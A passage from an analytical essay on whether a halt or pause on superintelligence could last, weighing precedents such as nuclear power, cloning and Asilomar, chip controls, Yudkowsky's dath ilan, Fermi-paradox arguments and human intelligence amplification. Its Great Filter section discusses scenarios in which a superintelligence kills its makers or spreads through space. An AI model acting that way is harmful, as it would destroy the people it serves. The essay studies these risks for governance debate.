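These accidents had different effects in different countries. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that China's nuclear output rose by almost 800% in two decades, from a low base, while American output stayed flat. American restraint may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links renewed interest in nuclear power to technology companies that need electricity for AI, though it adds that delays and high costs ruined earlier American revivals. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart.

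An accident is most likely to end a technology that already has a good alternative. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, in front of newsreel cameras, and 36 people died. Helium, which does not burn, would have made German airships much safer, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and refused to sell it to Germany. Passenger airships never recovered, but travellers lost very little, because by 1939 Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane. The fire probably hastened the end of an industry that aeroplanes would soon have replaced anyway.

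### Cloning and edited embryos

Human cloning is the best example for people who think a taboo can stop a technology. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the one success in 277 attempts, which suggested that using the method on people would be cruel as well as unreliable. Many governments banned human cloning. No binding global treaty or US federal law prohibits it, yet nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

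Scientists have cloned monkeys, and companies clone horses and pets, so the ability to clone people has probably improved, even though nobody appears to use it. Bostrom allows for a similar possibility, in which a civilisation obtains a capability and keeps deciding not to use it. Human cloning is easier to keep deciding against because few people want it badly and most would-be parents have other options.

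Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until the safety questions were resolved. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used a forged ethics approval. Other scientists condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work an explicit crime.

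One determined scientist with a small team was enough to break the rule. Three children were born from his experiments, but there was no global catastrophe, and governments had time to strengthen it. A taboo can survive breaches that each do limited harm, but the harm from building superintelligence may not be limited.

Genetics provides another example of a pause. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. The field was small, most of it depended on public funding, and nobody was yet selling a product. The scientists also knew roughly what precautions would make the work safe, whereas AI developers do not agree on what would make superintelligence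 safe.

### Why some restraint lasts

None of these cases lasted close to the thousand years or more that Cappelen and colleagues say a ban would need to last, but several lasted longer than the few decades that many advocates of a pause want. Restraint tends to last longer when one authority can decide for everyone whose restraint is needed. The Tokugawa shoguns could do this within Japan, and their system ended when outsiders arrived. Nuclear power has continued to spread because each country decides for itself. No single authority controls AI, and at least two governments and several companies would have to stop developing it. But the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated, which gives the United States and a few of its allies some power over everyone else.

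Governments find it harder to give up a technology that has military value. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because the United States had better weapons. South Africa, which dismantled six bombs around 1990, is the only country to have given up a whole nuclear arsenal that it built itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up warheads that they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Many of the countries on Maas's list abandoned their programmes while an ally protected them with its own nuclear weapons. Advanced AI looks useful for espionage, cyberattacks and planning as well as for weapons, so governments will be reluctant to give it up. An ally's protection might persuade smaller countries to do so, but it could not persuade both the United States and China.

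People also hold back more readily when they can see the harm. Korzekwa finds that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He can't tell how much such events cause the opposition and how much they just give it a good example. Visible harm is also an unreliable guide to how dangerous a technology is. Coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do, but not in a single memorable disaster. AI has begun to cause alarming incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but none has yet affected people as strongly as Chernobyl did.

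A ban is much weaker if people can break it in secret. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas Soviet scientists could develop germ weapons in laboratories that were supposedly making medicines. AI falls between the two. Large data centres are easy to see, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Tracking chips is practical because so few companies can make them. To keep it practical, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into ways of making chips that inspectors could not track.

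That advantage may be temporary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast. AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing methods for spreading training across many sites. Nobody knows how many chips in how many places would be too many for governments to restrain AI, so they might discover the limit only after passing it. In this respect, AI is becoming less like nuclear power and more like biological weapons.

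A technology is easier to give up when it has a substitute. Passengers could take aeroplanes instead of airships, and countries without reactors could burn gas. Industry gave up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer more easily because it could develop replacements. Existing AI and Aguirre's Tool AI could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, such as better medical research. But they would be poor substitutes if a government wants superintelligence to become more powerful than its rivals.

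According to Maas, people also found it easier to give up a technology that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and could not earn money along the way. Control by a single institution or public dislike of the technology helped too. He judged in 2022 that these features were weak or absent in AI. Public unease has become more visible since then, but the commercial obstacle to giving up AI has grown, because companies now earn billions from each generation of models while they build the next.

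### Stopping use without stopping knowledge

Most of these precedents limited what people did in certain places but left the knowledge available everywhere. Italy closed its reactors, but Italian students could still learn nuclear physics and France could still build more reactors of its own. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban as successful as Italy's would achieve little, because another country could still build that system.

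His work also contains a partial reply, which is that limiting the use of a technology often slows its development. Manufacturers normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and new rules reduced the number of plants and the opportunities to experiment. Companies then learned less about building them cheaply and safely, which made new plants still less attractive. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering said that nobody had shown it to be safe, and their opposition prevented the experiments that might have shown this.

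The reply is weaker for AI, as Korzekwa recognises, because a company could test and improve a dangerous system internally without selling it. Cutting off customers would still leave less money for the next system, and limits on training would slow research further as long as research depends on scarce chips.

Geoengineering is also a partial exception to the objection, because scientists in different countries held back from the research itself. But they did so for only about three decades, and hardly anyone was trying to turn the idea into a business.

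### The money at stake

None of these technologies promised its developers as much money as AI does, though AI Impacts can show that society gave up enormous benefits. Korzekwa puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, and thinks faster covid vaccines could also have been worth trillions. In 2023 he compared these sums with annual AI funding of about $100 billion, but that comparison is now badly out of date. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of it was for AI.

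The more serious problem is that much of the benefit would have gone to people other than the developers. A cooler planet would help billions of people, but whoever cooled it could not charge them for it. Pfizer would have saved lives by finishing its covid vaccine a month earlier, but it might not have earned much more. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create.

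Heninger's estimate for American nuclear power shows the difference. He supposes that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 0.8 billion megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal and cost $20 less per megawatt-hour:

0.8 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

That is only about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. The change would also prevent up to 20,000 early deaths and about $30 billion of climate damage a year, but a power company could not sell those benefits, so the financial temptation was much smaller than society's total loss.

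AI also repays investment far sooner than a nuclear reactor does. One commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a LessWrong post that uses nuclear power as a precedent, objects that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI would therefore face companies that are already profitable or expect to be soon, as well as the workers and investors who depend on them.

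Defenders of restraint can answer that regulators sometimes make companies give up money. Drug companies, for example, must spend billions of dollars a year on trials before they can sell new medicines. A narrow halt would also let companies keep selling the AI they already have, so they would lose only the additional profit from more powerful systems.

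## Whether a more intelligent civilisation would stop in time

All these precedents come from human societies, and a more intelligent civilisation might do better. Carlsmith thinks a wiser one would restrain itself, but people can be intelligent without being wise. Whether greater intelligence helps depends on whether enough people understand the danger and can act together to stop it before anybody is able to build dangerous AI.

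A more intelligent civilisation would be able to make dangerous AI sooner, but it would also be ready to stop sooner, because clever people invent things earlier and foresee more. Suppose, for example, that humans need 100 years from the first computers to make dangerous AI possible, but 120 years to be ready to stop it. Another species might do either faster.

| Speed compared with humans | Dangerous AI possible after | Ready to stop after | Outcome |
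|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 years | 120 years | 20 years too late |
| Everything twice as fast | 50 years | 60 years | 10 years too late |
| Engineering 3 times as fast, understanding and agreement 1.5 times | 33 years | 80 years | 47 years too late |
| Engineering 1.5 times as fast, understanding and agreement twice | 67 years | 60 years | 7 years to spare |

If a species does its engineering *e* times as fast as humans, and reaches understanding and agreement *c* times as fast, it stops in time when:

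120/*c* < 100/*e*

With these numbers, *c* must be more than 1.2 times *e*. Speeding up both kinds of work equally never changes which date comes first.

Intelligence may speed up agreement less than it speeds up engineering, because much of reaching agreement is waiting for elections, for negotiators to meet and for opponents to change their minds. If 40 of the 120 years are waiting that intelligence cannot shorten, the species in the last row is ready after 80 years instead of 60, which is 13 years after dangerous AI arrives. Engineers also have to wait for chip factories and long experiments, so dangerous AI would be delayed somewhat too.

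On Earth, I. J. Good described runaway machine intelligence in 1965, decades before anyone could build it. The AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 understand the technology about as well as anyone, but they needed a way to act together more than they needed greater intelligence.

### Dath ilan

Yudkowsky's fiction includes a civilisation that stops in time, on an alternative Earth called dath ilan. He introduced it in an April Fools' Day post, in which he claimed to have come from there, and developed it in later stories. Its Keepers have the job of thinking carefully about dangerous ideas. Some generations before the stories take place, the highest Keeper called an emergency meeting of the world's 324 Representatives and told them that the universe was more dangerous than anyone had hoped. She said that civilisation had to slow or halt several major technologies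 and accept far more electronic surveillance. About a fifth of the world's cleverest people, then and in future, would pretend to retire and join a secret project. She could have explained why, but said that telling even the Representatives would add to the risk.

Dath ilan then hid its history. Ordinary citizens never hear about superintelligence, and computers have stopped improving, though engineers could have built faster chips. But this is a pause, because Yudkowsky expects his fictional world to solve the alignment problem eventually. He has confirmed that a figure of 97% in one of the stories is his estimate of how often it would succeed.

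The story assumes away most of the difficulties that a real halt would face. The Representatives can decide for the whole planet, so there are no rival countries. They trust an expert who withholds her reasons, and a huge project stays secret for generations. The halt also depends on the Keepers remaining honest, and one character admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the entire civilisation. Dath ilan is useful for working out what a successful halt might require, but it is not evidence that a real civilisation could achieve one, because an author can make any plan succeed.

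Even in the story, the restructuring comes only after the world is at risk of building superintelligence. Dath ilan can react in time because its people were already unusually good at coordinating. One reader doubts that such a society would normally appear early enough, because it seems to need widespread mathematical sophistication, and that may not arise long before AI does. Hiding the danger also means that a brilliant student who rediscovered the idea of superintelligence alone would have no warning that it was dangerous. Tegmark's "1984" state, which also deletes the idea from the record, has the same weakness.

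### Whether other species would do better

Soares guessed in 2022 that a fair number of alien species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, would have no internal race and so no need to rush. He also made what he called a wild guess that about one third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI.

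Soares expected most of the other two thirds to build superintelligence safely rather than give it up. He thought better coordination gives a species time to solve the problem, as in dath ilan. He considered a permanent halt neither likely nor desirable, and thought it implausible that humans would never build superintelligence.

Soares considered what would happen if humans somehow could never build superintelligence. He gave a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe. Without aliens, he thought humans would probably do fine but achieve far less than they could with a safe superintelligence. The alien threat hardly matters to a halt of a few thousand years. Soares thought the nearest aliens were probably more than 100 million light years away, so people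 might not meet them for hundreds of millions of years.

There is also reason to doubt that other species would be much cleverer than humans at the same stage. Humans began to build a technological civilisation almost as soon as they were intelligent enough. If a slightly less intelligent ape could have managed it, that ape would have got there first. Technology then develops much faster than brains evolve, so a species may reach AI with little more intelligence than it needed to begin. There could be exceptions, such as an underwater species that could not light fires and might become very clever long before it could smelt metal.

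Some contributors to LessWrong argue that science itself leads every civilisation to keep advancing. A little science gives people better tools and theories, which make the next discoveries easier, and the incentive to continue grows as they learn more. On this view, a civilisation stalls only if it destroys itself or falls under a totalitarian world government that nobody can escape. Unlike Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition, this one applies even to a civilisation with no rivals.

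The argument fits modern history well, but it is less convincing for the roughly 300,000 years in which humans mostly learned very slowly. It also explains only why knowledge in general keeps growing, so a civilisation could still refuse one application. That refusal becomes harder to enforce as other research advances, as with Bostrom's completion conjecture.

### Evidence from a silent sky

If other civilisations have faced the same choice, their fate might be a clue to ours. But astronomers have found no sign of any, which is puzzling if the universe is as hospitable to life as it seems. They call this the Fermi paradox. The economist Robin Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever prevents lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread visibly through space.

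The astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is the reason such civilisations are rare. Rival groups might use AI weapons that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Some of a civilisation's members could survive in settlements on other planets, but AI advances much faster than space travel. Garrett therefore supposes that a technological civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

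He checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, *N*, that are sending out radio signals at any one time. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of them with planets, the number of suitable planets for each, and the chances that life, intelligence and technology appear there. It then multiplies the result by *L*, the number of years for which a civilisation transmits. With optimistic values for the chances of life, Garrett gets:

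*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*

One new civilisation appears each century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting at any time, and astronomers would be very lucky to find them.

The calculation shows that the silence is compatible with short-lived civilisations, but it is also compatible with long-lived ones. Garrett says that biologists suggest the chance of life is many orders of magnitude lower than he assumes. If the chance of life, intelligence and technology all appearing is a million times smaller than his figure, civilisations could each transmit for 100 million years and there would still be only about one transmitting in the Galaxy. Also, *L* measures how long a civilisation transmits, which may be much shorter than how long it survives.

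Garrett's optimistic figures are also consistent with some civilisations halting. If 1% of them stopped before building dangerous AI and went on transmitting for a million years, while the rest died out after 150 years, the average *L* would be about 10,000 years. There would then be about 100 transmitting civilisations, nearly all of them halted. They would typically be thousands of light years apart, and Garrett says that radio leakage like ours is hard to detect even from nearby stars, so present surveys could easily have missed them.

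Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose that some civilisations deliberately choose stability over growth. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth, crime and some other quantities grow faster than population. With a typical exponent of 1.2, a city with twice as many people has 2.3 times as much of each. In the Bettencourt group's growth equation, such an exponent makes the population and its demand for resources reach infinity in a finite time. To avoid this, the city needs a major innovation, which restarts the growth from a higher level. Each tenfold increase in population shortens the interval between these necessary innovations by about 37%.

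Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into something like one city, and that a planetary civilisation eventually needs innovations faster than it can produce them. It then collapses, which they call "burnout". To avoid this, it has to realise where it is heading and discover how to change course before burnout arrives. They warn that the science that reveals the danger may itself be a product of the growth that causes it, so there may be little time to act. This warning applies to AI too.

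In Wong and Bartlett's "homeostatic awakening", a civilisation stops pursuing endless growth in population and energy use but can keep making discoveries, so this is not quite a deliberate halt in technology. The danger they describe is exhaustion in general, and AI is only one thing that might speed it up. As small precedents, they mention the recovery of the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. They say there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis.

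Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that findings about cities apply to whole civilisations. They note that cities themselves vary, with crime in Indian cities growing more slowly than population. Wong and Bartlett's examples of collapse, such as Babylon and Angkor, were also local, and neighbouring societies took over much of what those places had built. Jackson and Criado-Perez expect some civilisations to learn from such failures and keep expanding, and even a few exceptions would undermine Wong and Bartlett's explanation.

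A rough calculation shows how strong that objection is. If one civilisation has appeared each century for the past 100 million years, there have been a million. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of spreading across the Galaxy, there is about a 63% chance that at least one would have done so. Voluntary halts could therefore explain the silence only if almost every civilisation halted and hardly any later reversed that decision. Garrett's explanation requires AI disasters to stop civilisations just as reliably. The silence is much easier to explain if few civilisations ever arise.

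Halting and destruction could both leave the sky quiet. If they would leave it equally quiet, someone who thinks destruction is three times as likely as a halt should still think so after finding the sky quiet. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that the silence fits their theory whether nearly all civilisations awaken or hardly any do. Finding a ruined or heavily polluted planet could help to tell the two apart, and they think civilisations close to burnout might be the easiest to detect.

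A civilisation may also be quiet without having halted its technology. In a 2024 paper described on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and colleagues calculated that 30 billion people with a high standard of living would use far less energy than the sunlight reaching their planet. Such people might have little reason to expand across the Galaxy. A large future space telescope would need several hundred hours to reliably detect solar panels on an Earth-like planet about 30 light years away, even if they covered 23% of its land.

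An AI that outlived its makers might be much easier to see. Hanson remarked that an unfriendly super-AI cannot be the disaster that explains the silence, "because that should be visible". In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI), Gregory Lewis argues that if such systems often destroyed their makers and then spread through space to gather resources, people should see them spreading, or the systems should have reached Earth already. Garrett says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel, which makes his explanation harder to defend.

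The argument applies only to AI that survives and expands. In Garrett's scenario, nuclear war destroys the AI along with its makers. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that most unfriendly AIs might break down because their goals are contradictory or stop making sense as they learn more about the world. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes that civilisations die out through falling birth rates and that their machines, which never become conscious, then stop working. But machines could spread without being conscious, as bacteria do.

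An AI could also expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports Popov's suggestion that AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expanding for prestige or romance. According to the paper, civilisations might give up crewed missions and galactic empires, but it is hard to explain why one with advanced AI and automated industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. Human telescopes could easily miss these. So our failure to detect aliens is some evidence against AI that visibly rebuilds whole galaxies nearby, but it does not show that AI is safe for the people who build it.

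### Making people more intelligent during a halt

People could try to raise their own intelligence during a halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways of doing this, argues for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification. He expects the most feasible method to be reprogenetics, which means selecting or editing the genes of future children.

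His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the goal as creating many people whose mental abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, so probably nobody ever has. A later essay of his uses a more modest example, an increase of 30 to 50 IQ points.

Part of his case is the reversal test, a thought experiment that Bostrom helped to devise. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the danger. He also thinks that a world with millions of geniuses already curing cancer and ageing would have less reason to risk building superintelligence.

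More specifically, Benson-Tilsen argues that developers can fail to build a powerful AI many times and learn from each failure, because a system that does not work doesn't kill anyone. But they may get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, so they have to foresee what could go wrong, which depends more on intelligence than trial and error does. Smarter researchers might also be quicker to see that their own work is dangerous. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them.

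In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons to think the opposite, without endorsing them all. Greater intelligence would most help research that depends on difficult new ideas, including work on entirely new kinds of AI that limits on chips would hardly restrict. It would help regulation much less, because regulation depends on patiently explaining the danger to politicians and voters, most of whom would not be enhanced. It might also help safety research less, because that field has fewer useful experiments to run and is harder to divide among many people.

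Benson-Tilsen also answers the reversal test. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken them even if more intelligence would be better in the long run. Enhanced people might form a close community that shares the same mistakes, and the rest of society might trust them too much. They might also be more capable without being wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control.

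The evidence from very intelligent people today is discouraging. A commenter on the essay estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and notes that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Others in the discussion think the number is too high, but even one million would far exceed the number of people working on the problem. This suggests that intelligence alone does little to make people choose the most important problems, though the lack of jobs and money in the field may also be a reason. Selecting for wisdom directly would be difficult, because no test measures it as well as the IQ test measures intelligence.

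The proposal also needs a halt long enough for the children to grow up. According to one estimate in the discussion, scientists with $200 million to $1 billion in funding might develop a strong method within 5 to 10 years. The first children would need another 20 to 25 years to become researchers, making 25 to 35 years in all. A halt with a 1% chance of breaking down each year would have a 70% to 78% chance of lasting that long. But another commenter expects the technology to take about 50 years, partly because scientists would have to watch one generation grow up before making larger changes to the next.

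In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen therefore calls a pause the top priority if AI is coming soon, and presents enhancement as the way out that people will need in the long run. He thinks that achieving it in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. He still believes enhancement would help overall, though he is not sure.

Time would be short even if the halt held. In the earlier example, a successful research ban kept a large training run above MIRI's ceiling for 34 years. Someone born six years into that halt would be 28 when the protection ran out. If enhanced researchers then sped up the improvement of AI methods, governments would have to tighten the limits on chips faster.

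Enhancing intelligence fits a pause better than a permanent halt. During a pause, enhanced researchers could work on the safety problem and help end it. Under a permanent halt, a more intelligent population might better understand the reasons for the ban, but a smaller group with fewer chips would be able to break it.
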